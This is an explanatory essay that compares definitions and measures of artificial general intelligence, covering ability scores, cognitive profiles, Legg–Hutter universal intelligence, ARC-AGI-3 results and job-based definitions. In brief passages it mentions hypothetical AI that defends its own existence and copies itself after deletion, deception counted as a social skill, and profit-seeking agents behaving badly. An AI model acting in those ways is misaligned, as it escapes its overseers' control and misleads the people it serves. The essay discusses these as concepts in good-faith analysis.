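Here *s*₁ to *sₙ* are the scores for the separate abilities. AGI*ₚ* is the ordinary average when *p* = 1, approaches the geometric mean as *p* falls toward 0, and is the harmonic mean when *p* = −1. Low scores reduce the harmonic mean the most. A system with 100% in one ability and 25% in another gets 62.5%, 50% and 40% on the three averages, while a system with 100% and 0% gets 50%, 0% and 0%. Fourati's final score, the average of AGI*ₚ* over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, is 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5, the latter based on the earlier total of 58%.

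The low figure for GPT-5 is almost entirely due to its one zero. Fourati simulated a successor that scored 30% in memory storage and was otherwise identical, and found that the result rose substantially. Putting the numbers through his formula gives about 55%, although the ordinary average rises only from 58% to 61%. Even a rise from 0% to 1% in memory storage would lift the coherence score from 24% to about 36%. So the measure is most sensitive near zero, where a rough test is least able to tell a very weak ability from none. (To keep the formula from breaking down, Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny positive number.)

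Fourati holds that a system that fails completely at an essential ability isn't general, whatever its average score. This is plausible for memory but less so when applied to every ability on the list. The hypothetical 90% system with amnesia would score about 38% on his measure, and so would a deaf person with full marks in everything else. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, by contrast, allow that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently.

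Fourati supported his 24% by noting that it was closer than the ordinary average to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This was thin evidence from the start, and scores on the benchmark have since risen quickly, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reaching 85% by April 2026, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). A coherence score near 85% would require strong results in all ten abilities, which success at puzzles alone cannot establish.

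### Scores for the models of 2026

The scores of 27% and 57% are for systems that OpenAI has long since replaced. In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for their definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the November 2026 paper on human-AI coevolution still used their 2025 figures. Nobody seems to have published all ten scores for a 2026 model, so we can only guess how far the total has risen.

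Some of the separate abilities have clearly improved. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra set a record on ARC-AGI-3, whose environments resemble the items that Hendrycks and colleagues count as on-the-spot reasoning. Astra got the lower of its two scores with standard software that let it carry forward notes it chose to keep, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It got the higher score with OpenAI's own software, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*.

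Such software makes memory storage harder to score. An agent might write down what it learns each day and read the file the next morning. Hendrycks and colleagues might well call this another contortion, since they have in mind a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Burnell and colleagues would presumably give the agent credit, because they want to measure how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever the mechanism. Under the 2025 weighting, that decision could change a system's total by up to ten points.

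Whether a system counts as AGI can depend even more on the capability definition than on which system is being judged. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used several families of definition to test the claim that generative AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on performance supported the claim. The approach of Hendrycks and colleagues did not, because a system can do better on many tasks and still have no long-term memory. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone and used sources from 2024 and 2025, so the comparison is more useful for showing how definitions differ than for judging the systems of late 2026.

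### A profile instead of a total

Burnell and colleagues thought that earlier efforts, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, did not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with real people. Their March 2026 framework has ten faculties. Eight are building blocks:

- perception
- generation, meaning the production of text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
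- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition
- executive functions, such as planning and holding back a habitual response

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

The list overlaps with the 2025 one but groups abilities differently. It treats mathematics and general knowledge as parts of reasoning, problem solving and memory, and adds separate entries for attention and metacognition. It leaves out speed because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections, though Burnell and colleagues still want testers to record it.

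Their protocol has three stages:

1. Testers give the system a broad set of tasks aimed at particular abilities. The tasks should vary in format and difficulty, stay private so that no developer can train on them, and undergo an independent audit.
2. A large, representative sample of adults does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools.
3. For each faculty, the testers work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms, and plot the ten results as a profile.

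In a profile, strong scores in some faculties cannot hide a zero in another. A system below the human median in even one faculty has a significant weakness, and Burnell and colleagues expect it to struggle in at least some real situations. A system above the median in all ten faculties should do well in many situations. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no sample captures everything people can do.

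Most people would fail a test that required them to beat the median in all ten faculties, even though the standard for each faculty sounds average. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would pass (½ multiplied by itself ten times is 1/1,024). Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share would be larger. It would be one in eleven if scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties. Burnell and colleagues avoid this problem by not specifying which profile would make a system an AGI, but as a result their framework cannot be used to settle whether a system is one.

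The framework has not yet been used to assess any real system either, because the profiles in the paper are hypothetical. Good tests exist for some faculties, such as perception and problem solving, but there are large gaps elsewhere. When Burnell and colleagues published the framework, Google offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The shortage of tests for executive functions makes agency harder to assess, because these are the abilities most closely tied to pursuing a goal.

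### Where goals come back in

None of these definitions requires a system to have goals of its own, but the question of agency is hard to avoid. In response to the objection that an AGI must have agency, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared a language model with a screwdriver, which has a purpose but whose agency, if any, belongs to the person who made it or uses it. They thought a general model was harder to dismiss as just a tool, because it can do things its makers never imagined and can even write prompts for itself. They recommended separating intelligence from consciousness and sentience, but thought agency needed more careful consideration.

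Hendrycks and colleagues count planning as a cognitive ability and define it as devising a sequence of actions to achieve a specific goal. Their example is planning a 14-day trip to London, Bucharest and Reykjavik, with limited flights and a friend to meet in Bucharest on certain days. An oracle could solve this, because it would only have to write an itinerary for somebody else to follow.

Burnell and colleagues go further by including the ability to set and maintain goals that organize and direct action among their executive functions, and operating a computer and using tools in their generation faculty. They also include prospective memory, the ability to remember to do something at the right moment, such as buying milk when at the store. A system that can only answer questions would probably score lower on some of these. The framework therefore requires a good deal of agency, but only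 as an ability. It doesn't seem to require volition, since they don't specify that the goals must be the system's own. Intermediate goals in the service of an assigned task would seem to be enough.

Burnell and colleagues distinguish a system's abilities from its propensities, meaning what it tends to do with those abilities. Propensities include willingness to take risks and alignment with human values. They leave these to other tests but insist that they are critical for decisions about deployment. The framework lists deception among the social skills, with a note that it could be harmful. A system that can mislead people skillfully therefore has a social ability that a clumsier system lacks, but whether it actually misleads its users is a propensity and doesn't affect its profile.

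The distinction is harder to draw in practice, because a test can record only what a system does. A model that could plan a project but stops halfway gets the same mark as one that can't plan. This is a particular problem for maintaining goals, because being able to keep a goal for ten hours differs from tending to do so, but the evidence for both is that the system did it.

Some items in the 2025 definition also look more like tendencies than abilities. One memory task is to apply a user's preferences "consistently and unprompted", which depends on what the system does when nobody asks. Another 4% of the total goes to avoiding hallucinations, or invented facts. A model could raise that score without learning anything new by admitting more often that it doesn't know. Knowing when to admit ignorance is arguably an ability too, and Burnell and colleagues count accurate confidence as part of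 metacognition, but the score measures that ability only if the model also tends to use it.

Hendrycks and colleagues exclude the more independent kinds of behavior from AGI by naming them separately. "Self-Sustaining AI" can operate autonomously indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. "Recursive AI" can carry out the whole process of AI research and development without human input, producing markedly more advanced systems. They also separate AGI from "Replacement AI", which does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. They say that strategically important kinds of AI like these can arrive before or after AGI. For example, a program with little general capability might come close to being self-sustaining if it earned enough to rent its own servers and copied itself whenever someone deleted it, while a highly capable system that only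 answered questions would not.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) makes a similar division. It treats the ten abilities as a measure of how well a system can think and adds separate scales for qualities such as tool use, self-revision and economic output. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues define even their independent systems by what those systems *can* do. A laboratory could own a Recursive AI that is able to work alone but never does, because it must wait for a researcher's approval before every experiment.

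## Intelligence as an agent's success at reaching goals

Shane Legg helped write a definition of intelligence based on agents and goals long before he described AGI in terms of typical cognitive tasks. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Marcus Hutter compared definitions of human intelligence, mostly from psychologists. Most of these definitions described someone who interacts with an environment, succeeds at some objective there, and copes with situations that nobody could fully anticipate. Legg and Hutter combined these features into one sentence, which defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

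Their mathematical version requires much less of an agent than that sentence suggests, even though the sentence seems to rule out intelligence in any system without agency.

### A loop of actions and rewards

In the mathematical version, the agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1 showing how good the agent's situation is, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is always to collect reward, but each environment gives reward for different things, so the same setup can represent a chess game, a maze or an exam. Legg and Hutter used rewards because they work without language, in the way that well-timed treats teach a dog to roll over.

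Their example is a game in which the agent guesses the number of heads in a toss of two coins and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one head, which wins half the time. If each coin instead lands heads 90% of the time, two heads will come up in 81% of tosses, and an agent that notices the pattern will change its guess to two.

When rewards are added up, which of two agents scores higher can depend on when the counting stops. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another experiments for 80 turns, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns it trails by 900 to 936. To avoid choosing a cutoff, Legg and Hutter allowed only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, however many turns the interaction lasts. How much early success matters then depends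 on the environment.

### The formula

An agent's universal intelligence is a weighted sum of its success in every such environment:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over all *μ* in *E*

- *π* is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- *μ* is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward after any history.
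- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that agent *π* can expect to collect in environment *μ*.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The length depends on a "reference machine", the idealized general-purpose computer that runs the program.
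- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of program.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

Some environments have to count for more than others, because there are infinitely many and equal weights would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is preferable. If an intelligence test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, even though the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next.

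Here is a toy version with only three environments, whose shortest programs are one, two and three bits long:

| Environment | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Middle | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Most complex | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Weighted total | | 0.525 | 0.55 |

Agent A scores 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.525, and agent B scores 0.25 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.55. B's breadth gives it the higher score, but only narrowly, because A specializes in the environment with the most weight. On a plain average, B would score 0.7 and A about 0.43.

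An agent that specializes in one complicated task scores much lower. Deep Blue played superb chess but could do nothing else, and chess has little weight because its rules take a fairly long program to describe. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very basic learning program that only records which actions have led to reward after which observations.

### Why nobody can compute the score

No computer can work out *K* in general. Proving that a program is the shortest one for something requires ruling out every shorter program, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever finish. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge that a computer can only approach the score in the limit, and that this makes the score hard to turn into a practical test.

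Legg and Hutter did not think this made the definition useless. Mathematicians have a good definition of a random sequence, although no finite set of checks can prove that a sequence is random. To test agents in practice, they suggested using a large sample of simulated environments and replacing *K* with a measure that also counts a program's running time.

The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem. Suppose a different machine needs one more bit to describe each of the two harder environments in the toy example. Their weights fall to 1/8 and 1/16, and the totals become 0.4875 for A and 0.4 for B. A now ranks as more intelligent, although neither agent has changed. Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way, but expected the choice between simple reference machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents.

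Eight years later, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that the choice of reference machine can drastically change an agent's score. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI gets the highest possible score if its weights match those in the measure. But another reference machine gives almost all the weight to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to "hell", where the reward is zero forever, and every other first action leads to "heaven", where the reward is always at its maximum. If the measure uses that machine, AIXI scores close to 0, and any agent that starts with a different action scores close to 1.

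A similar trick can raise the score of any agent that a computer could run. Most of the weight goes to an environment that punishes every departure from what that agent would do. An agent that does nothing can therefore get very close to the top score. Leike and Hutter concluded that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

The machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural. The proofs don't show that two sensible machines would give a real system very different scores. But nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which machines are sensible. One could require that a machine be easy to simulate on some standard computer, but somebody would have to choose that computer. Others doubt the weighting itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments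 but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

### How little agency the measure requires

In this framework, an "agent" is any rule that maps histories to actions, which is less than most philosophical accounts of agency require. Legg and Hutter's examples include an algorithm that outputs the digits of √*e* and a person pressing buttons on a keyboard. A program that always guesses one head is also an agent, as is a huge table of answers prepared in advance. Legg and Hutter would call the table intelligent if it scored well, because they care only about how well a system works.

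They write that intelligence comes into effect when an agent has an objective it "actively pursues", but their formula only adds up rewards. A system that collects a reward by following a fixed routine therefore scores the same as one that actively pursues it.

The measure doesn't require volition either, because the environment supplies the goal. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that this is unrealistic for people, whose pains and pleasures arise inside them. But if agents controlled their own rewards, the scores would be meaningless, because the perfect agent could give itself the maximum reward all day. They compare this to taking drugs. The measure doesn't require autonomy, since the loop can represent a supervised system as easily as an unsupervised one. An engineer who approves or blocks each command can be treated as part of the environment.

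### The oracle without goals

Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues objected in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" (2023) that the definition leaves out an oracle without goals. They seem to be right about the one-sentence version, since a machine with no goals can't achieve any, however well it answers questions.

Legg and Hutter's paper contains most of a reply. Legg and Hutter allow that something without an objective might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but say that nobody could observe its intelligence. Once someone asks it a question, there is an objective, even if it is the questioner's. They also say that seemingly any test can be written as an environment. For an exam, the questions are the observations, the answers are the actions, and the marks are the rewards. If there are ten questions worth 0.1 each and the oracle gets nine right, its *V* for that environment is 0.9,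 whether or not it aims for high marks.

I would not say this settles the matter, a cautious reader might reply, since exams are only a small part of *E*.

Legg and Hutter criticize question-and-answer tests such as José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, which asks for the missing letter in sequences such as a, a, z, c, y, e, x, _. (The answer is g, because two sequences alternate.) They praise the test's mathematical basis but object that the test-taker's answers never affect what happens next, whereas success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator". An oracle that excelled at such tests could still lose points wherever an agent has to experiment.

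The oracle's indifference to reward is also a problem. An environment can reward anything, including false answers. An oracle that always told the truth would score zero on a quiz that rewarded only false answers, even if it could easily have worked out what the quiz rewarded. The score therefore depends on propensity as well as capability. So Bubeck and colleagues have a point even if question answering fits the framework, because the measure can underrate a system that can earn rewards but isn't disposed to seek them.

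### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet objected to judging intelligence by success at all. He argued that developers can make a system succeed at almost any task by giving it enough built-in knowledge or enough practice. For example, OpenAI Five beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. Within days of its opening to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

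Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, accounting for its priors (what it knew at the start), its experience, and how far the tasks differ from anything it or its developers had seen. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled.

Legg and Hutter would judge the giant table of answers by its results, but Chollet would not call it intelligent, because he thinks a program that only stores an engineer's solution is no more intelligent than the paper on which someone has written a proof. The two views overlap, since a slow learner also loses rewards in Legg and Hutter's environments while it is learning.

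Chollet also rejected a single scale for all possible minds, arguing that human intelligence is itself specialized. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest one. He therefore proposed measuring AI against humans, on tasks within human experience. This avoids the need for a reference machine but still requires someone to choose the tasks.

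Chollet's definition requires no more volition than Legg and Hutter's. Each task comes with its own scoring rule, and Chollet assumes that the system tries to do well, but he does not model why. Aguilera Briones likewise finds that the definition applies whether or not a system sets its own goals, and warns that the tests based on it may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle.

### Games without instructions

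Those tests are the ARC-AGI series. The early versions were static puzzles, in which the test-taker works out a rule from a few examples of colored grids. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, replaced these with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or how to win. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, wanted to test four abilities:

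- exploration, or acting in order to get information
- modeling, or working out how the game behaves
- goal-setting, or identifying what to aim for
- planning and carrying out a route to that goal, with corrections along the way

The foundation calls goal-setting "a cornerstone of autonomy" and says that the player must rely partly on its own "intrinsic drive", which suggests volition. However, the player has to discover a goal that the designers chose. They built a winning condition into every level, and the instructions to the model include "Your goal is to win". In that respect the games are much like Legg and Hutter's loop, with progress to the next level as a rare reward.

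Scores depend on how many actions the AI takes compared with a human. If the human baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, it gets (10/20)² = 25% for that level, and if it takes 100 it gets 1%. Only moves in the game count, so time spent thinking doesn't lower the score. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that squaring the ratio heavily penalizes trial and error, so the scoring favors systems that analyze the grid and plan before they move. This fits poorly with a test of exploration, although a good explorer should also need fewer experiments.

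The human standard is a little lower than it sounds. The foundation reports that people can solve every game, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each one completed it. OpenAI later estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best AI model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

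### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra accounted for much of that jump in September, when it scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with OpenAI's features. The standard setup carries over only the model's own notes between moves, while OpenAI's features keep its hidden reasoning and condense the record when it gets too long.

The two headline scores also came from runs at different reasoning effort levels, but this doesn't explain the gap. ARC Prize published results for each level. At the maximum, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 98.6% with OpenAI's features. Two levels lower, at "high", it scored 54.8% and 99.9%. Even at "none", it scored 96.7% with OpenAI's features.

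An earlier model had shown the same effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when the software kept its reasoning between moves and condensed old material instead of deleting it. The choice of setup can therefore distort comparisons between models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people compared Astra's 99.9% with its predecessor's 7.8%, although only the second score came from the standard setup. With both models on the standard setup, the rise is still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

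With OpenAI's features and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating people from AI even after AI could finish the games. By Chollet's standard, Astra's efficiency is stronger evidence of intelligence than finishing the games would be, because it concerns how much experience the system needed. ARC Prize still declined to call Astra an AGI because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

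The right score depends on what one wants to rate. The standard setup is useful for comparing models under equal conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. But the setup partly tests how well a model takes notes. A person who forgot every thought between moves except what she had written down would probably play worse too, but few people would conclude that she had become less intelligent.

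Legg and Hutter's definition supports rating the whole system. Their agent chooses each action based on its complete history, so software that deletes part of that history changes the agent. The writer Benjamin Todd reached a similar view in *Do we already have AGI?* in early 2026. Some people had said that models already had the raw intelligence and lacked only the right software. Todd replied that if nobody had built the software yet, then AGI did not exist yet. By the same reasoning, software that a company has built and ships with its model should count in the model's favor.

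This holds best for software that helps with many kinds of tasks. OpenAI also uses the two settings in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, so they gave no special help with these games. By contrast, the ARC Prize Foundation found that software researchers had designed around a few of the games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. The researchers presumably supplied much of the intelligence behind the 97.1% score.

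## Definitions that require a system to work on its own

Several well-known definitions use paid work as their standard for advanced AI. Unlike a game, much of this work has no clear end or preset criterion for success, so the definitions have to address how much help the machine gets while it works.

The most influential definition of this kind is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Almost every word of this definition is open to interpretation.

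### OpenAI's charter, phrase by phrase

The charter's phrase "outperform humans" sets a higher standard than matching them, but the charter doesn't specify whether the machine has to beat typical workers or the best ones, or whether equally good work at a lower price would count. Katja Grace and colleagues gave a more exact definition in a 2017 survey of AI researchers, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Artificial intelligence*. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

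Whether a system does "most" work depends on how one counts. Imagine an economy of six cleaners who earn $30,000 each and four programmers who earn $100,000 each. A system that outperforms the programmers but can't clean covers 40% of the jobs but 69% of the pay ($400,000 out of $580,000). Prices also change, and a job may no longer be worth much once machines do it cheaply.

"Economically valuable work" seems to include roofing and nursing. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant physical jobs, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021. The plural "systems" is also imprecise, because several specialized programs, such as one for tax returns and another for legal research, might together satisfy the definition without any of them being general.

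"Autonomous" has at least three readings. Suppose a company uses an AI system to collect overdue bills.

- *No step-by-step supervision.* A manager tells the system on Monday to collect the overdue bills and doesn't check on it until Friday.
- *No human needed to start the work.* The system notices that some bills are overdue and begins to chase them without being told.
- *Goals of its own.* The system has its own view of whether collecting bills is worth doing, and might prefer to do something else.

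A system that works unsupervised or starts unprompted has a form of autonomy, while one that has its own goals has volition. Starting unprompted can be trivial, since a timer can launch a program every morning. It is much harder to notice that something needs doing when nobody has described it in advance.

Engineers sometimes also contrast "autonomous" with "automated." *The substitution of labor* distinguishes automation, where technology carries out a task automatically, from autonomous operation, where a system reaches a goal without predefined rules for how to do it. In this sense, a factory robot that repeats the same weld all night is automated, while a coding agent that works out its own approach is autonomous even if an engineer approves every command.

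Reading "autonomous" as "able to work unsupervised" best fits the rest of OpenAI's definition, which is about outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Most employees do what somebody else wants done, so a machine could outperform them without any goals of its own. But some valuable work, such as a research director's, consists largely of finding things to do, and a system that always waited for instructions would do it badly.

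Volition is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's plans, because the charter commits the company to trying to build AGI itself. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote on OpenAI's behalf that AI should help people pursue their goals and not "become untethered from them". They expect that deciding what is worth doing will remain a key role for people. This is evidence of the company's aims in 2026, and OpenAI may have had something vaguer in mind when it wrote the charter eight years earlier.

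### Whether OpenAI has changed its wording

The charter's definition was still on OpenAI's website, unchanged, in June 2026, but OpenAI has also used a different one. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither autonomy nor work. A brilliant system that only answered questions would meet this definition but not the charter's. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner lists both among several definitions that look alike but differ in their details.

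More recently, the company has tended to avoid defining the term. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI would aim for a true automated AI researcher by March 2028 "rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) kept the mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity but didn't explain what AGI was. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026).

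OpenAI's stated goal for 2028 also now involves less autonomy. Altman and Pachocki wrote in June 2026 that AI systems might by then do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research "in tandem with our own researchers". They also want to give everyone a "personal AGI" to use as they choose. It might work alone for long periods, but its owner would decide what it was for.

### Nilsson's employment test

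The idea of measuring AI by the jobs it can do is older than OpenAI. In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", in a passage that the Foresight Institute reprints. To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Nilsson would measure progress toward human-level AI by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably.

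"Acceptably" is a lower standard than "outperform", but Nilsson's range of jobs is very wide. He gave a sample of 22 from an American job-listing service, including paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper, and marriage and family counselor. By a rough count, a program without a body could do at most nine of them. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) treats Nilsson's test as even harder than Goertzel's, in which a robot must enroll at a university, attend classes and earn a degree.

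Nilsson expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all those jobs, and he answered, "After all, humans do all of those things." But humans do them collectively, and few paralegals could repair a small engine. A single program that passed the test would be far more versatile than any person, while a set of programs, one for each job, would be closer in versatility to a workforce.

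The test doesn't mention autonomy, but Nilsson distinguished between doing a job and helping with it. In *The Future of Work*, he used "strong AI" for the goal of automating every task that humans can perform and "weak AI" for the goal of simply helping them. Searle used "strong AI" in a different sense. A program that drafts contracts for a lawyer to correct is only a helper, however much time it saves her. Nilsson's standard thus requires agency and a good deal of unsupervised work, but not volition, since a hotel manager who has to find problems to solve can do that on the owner's behalf.

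### From $100,000 to $1 million

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now leads Microsoft's AI work, proposed a test in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (2023). He would give an AI $100,000 and tell it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The AI would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run marketing campaigns. He called a system that could do this "artificial capable intelligence" and placed it between existing AI and AGI.

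Suleyman wanted the AI to work "with minimal oversight", so the test doesn't require complete autonomy. A person would still give approval at various points, open a bank account and sign the contracts. The test doesn't require volition either, because the instruction supplies the main goal and the AI sets only intermediate goals, such as finding a cheaper supplier. Language Log quotes a press description of such programs as setting goals, which applies only to these intermediate ones.

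Profit is a noisy measure of ability. If a thousand agents each had a 1% chance of finding a hit product by luck, about ten would pass that way. The test could also get harder as AI improved, because thousands of equally skilled copies would compete for the same customers. Morris and colleagues like the test's emphasis on complex work in the real world, but they object that an AI told only to maximize profit might behave badly. Agarwal (2026) reports in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* that Suleyman now asks whether an agent can do it "legally", which excludes fraud but allows many unpleasant business practices.

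### Tasks that take weeks

Anthropic's chief executive takes a more detailed approach. Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, repeats his earlier definition of "powerful AI". It has several parts:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields.
- It has every interface available to a person working remotely, such as text, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet.
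- It can take on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and do them autonomously, as a smart employee would.
- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- Its developer has enough computing power to run millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

Amodei expects the AI to ask for clarification when it needs to, as a smart employee would, so autonomy in his sense allows some human involvement. A system that never asked questions would need people less, but it would probably also misunderstand some tasks and spend a long time on the wrong work.

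Amodei says that the system "can be given tasks", so it needs agency and autonomy but no goals of its own. When he imagines 50 million such systems as a "country of geniuses", he allows that they might be completely obedient or have strange and alien motivations. He wants people to study this uncertainty as one of the main risks, but the AI would be powerful in either case.

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), AI researcher Richard Ngo defines AGI on a scale of task length. A *t*-AGI is a system that outperforms most human experts at most kinds of mental work when each expert gets only time *t* per task. The time limit applies only to the experts.

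| *t* | Some of Ngo's examples |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Recognize objects in an image, answer a trivia question |
| 1 minute | Answer questions about a short text, justify an opinion |
| 1 hour | Sit an exam, diagnose a patient, run errands online |
| 1 day | Negotiate a business deal, develop a new app |
| 1 month | Found a startup, supervise a large project, master a new field |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

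The definition requires more agency as *t* increases. An oracle could be a 1-second AGI, but founding a startup means pursuing a plan for weeks while circumstances change. In 2023, Ngo predicted that by the end of 2025 AI would be better than any human at writing down effective plans, but that the best humans would still be better at sticking to a plan over several days. He added that writing plans down is of limited use because the best plan is often to try something, see what happens and try again.

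Ngo stopped at a year because he thought people could almost always split longer projects into pieces that don't require knowledge of the whole. One commenter replied that learning to be a surgeon takes more than a year and can't be skipped. Another doubted that a task's length determines its difficulty. Summarizing a 10,000-page book and inventing a new kind of laser sensor might each take a person a month, but the inventor has to develop concepts that nobody has written about. This commenter also pointed out that people choose for themselves which areas are worth exploring. Ngo's framework and later measurements of how long a task AI agents can complete mostly don't test that ability, because the tasks are assigned.

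### Agents after reasoners

In July 2024, OpenAI showed its staff a scale with five stages, which Bloomberg then reported. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists them:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation
2. Reasoners, with human-level problem-solving
3. Agents, which can take actions
4. Innovators, which can aid in invention
5. Organizations, which can do the work of an organization

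The news site PYMNTS adds that reasoners would solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate, and that agents could spend several days acting on a user's behalf. OpenAI thought at the time it was at the first stage and close to the second. Goldman (2024) noticed in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* that AGI itself wasn't on the list.

OpenAI seems right to treat sustained action as a further achievement by putting agents after reasoners, since a system could solve problems at a doctoral level and still lack that ability. But the next stage, aiding in invention, doesn't require sustained action. An oracle could suggest a new battery chemistry without acting for days, or at all. The stages may be a reasonable guess about the order in which abilities would arrive, but they don't show that each one requires the one before it.

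### The same skills without permission

Suppose a company builds a system that could do any of this work but allows it only to answer questions, so a person must carry out every step. Whether the system still qualifies depends on whether the definition is about what it can do or what it is allowed to do.

| Definition | Independence required | Does the forbidden system qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Unsupervised work, and probably finding some of it | Only if "autonomous" means able to work alone |
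| Employment test | Doing whole jobs, beyond helping with them | Yes, because the test concerns what programs are able to do |
| Suleyman's test | Pursuing an assigned goal for months, with a few approvals | It can't take the test, though it may have the skill |
| Amodei's powerful AI | Doing assigned tasks for up to weeks, with questions | Probably not until somebody connects it to the interfaces |
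| Ngo's *t*-AGI | Almost none at one second, a great deal at one month | Yes in principle, but hard to demonstrate for long tasks |
| OpenAI's five stages | None for reasoners, days of action for agents | As a reasoner, and as an agent if ability is enough |

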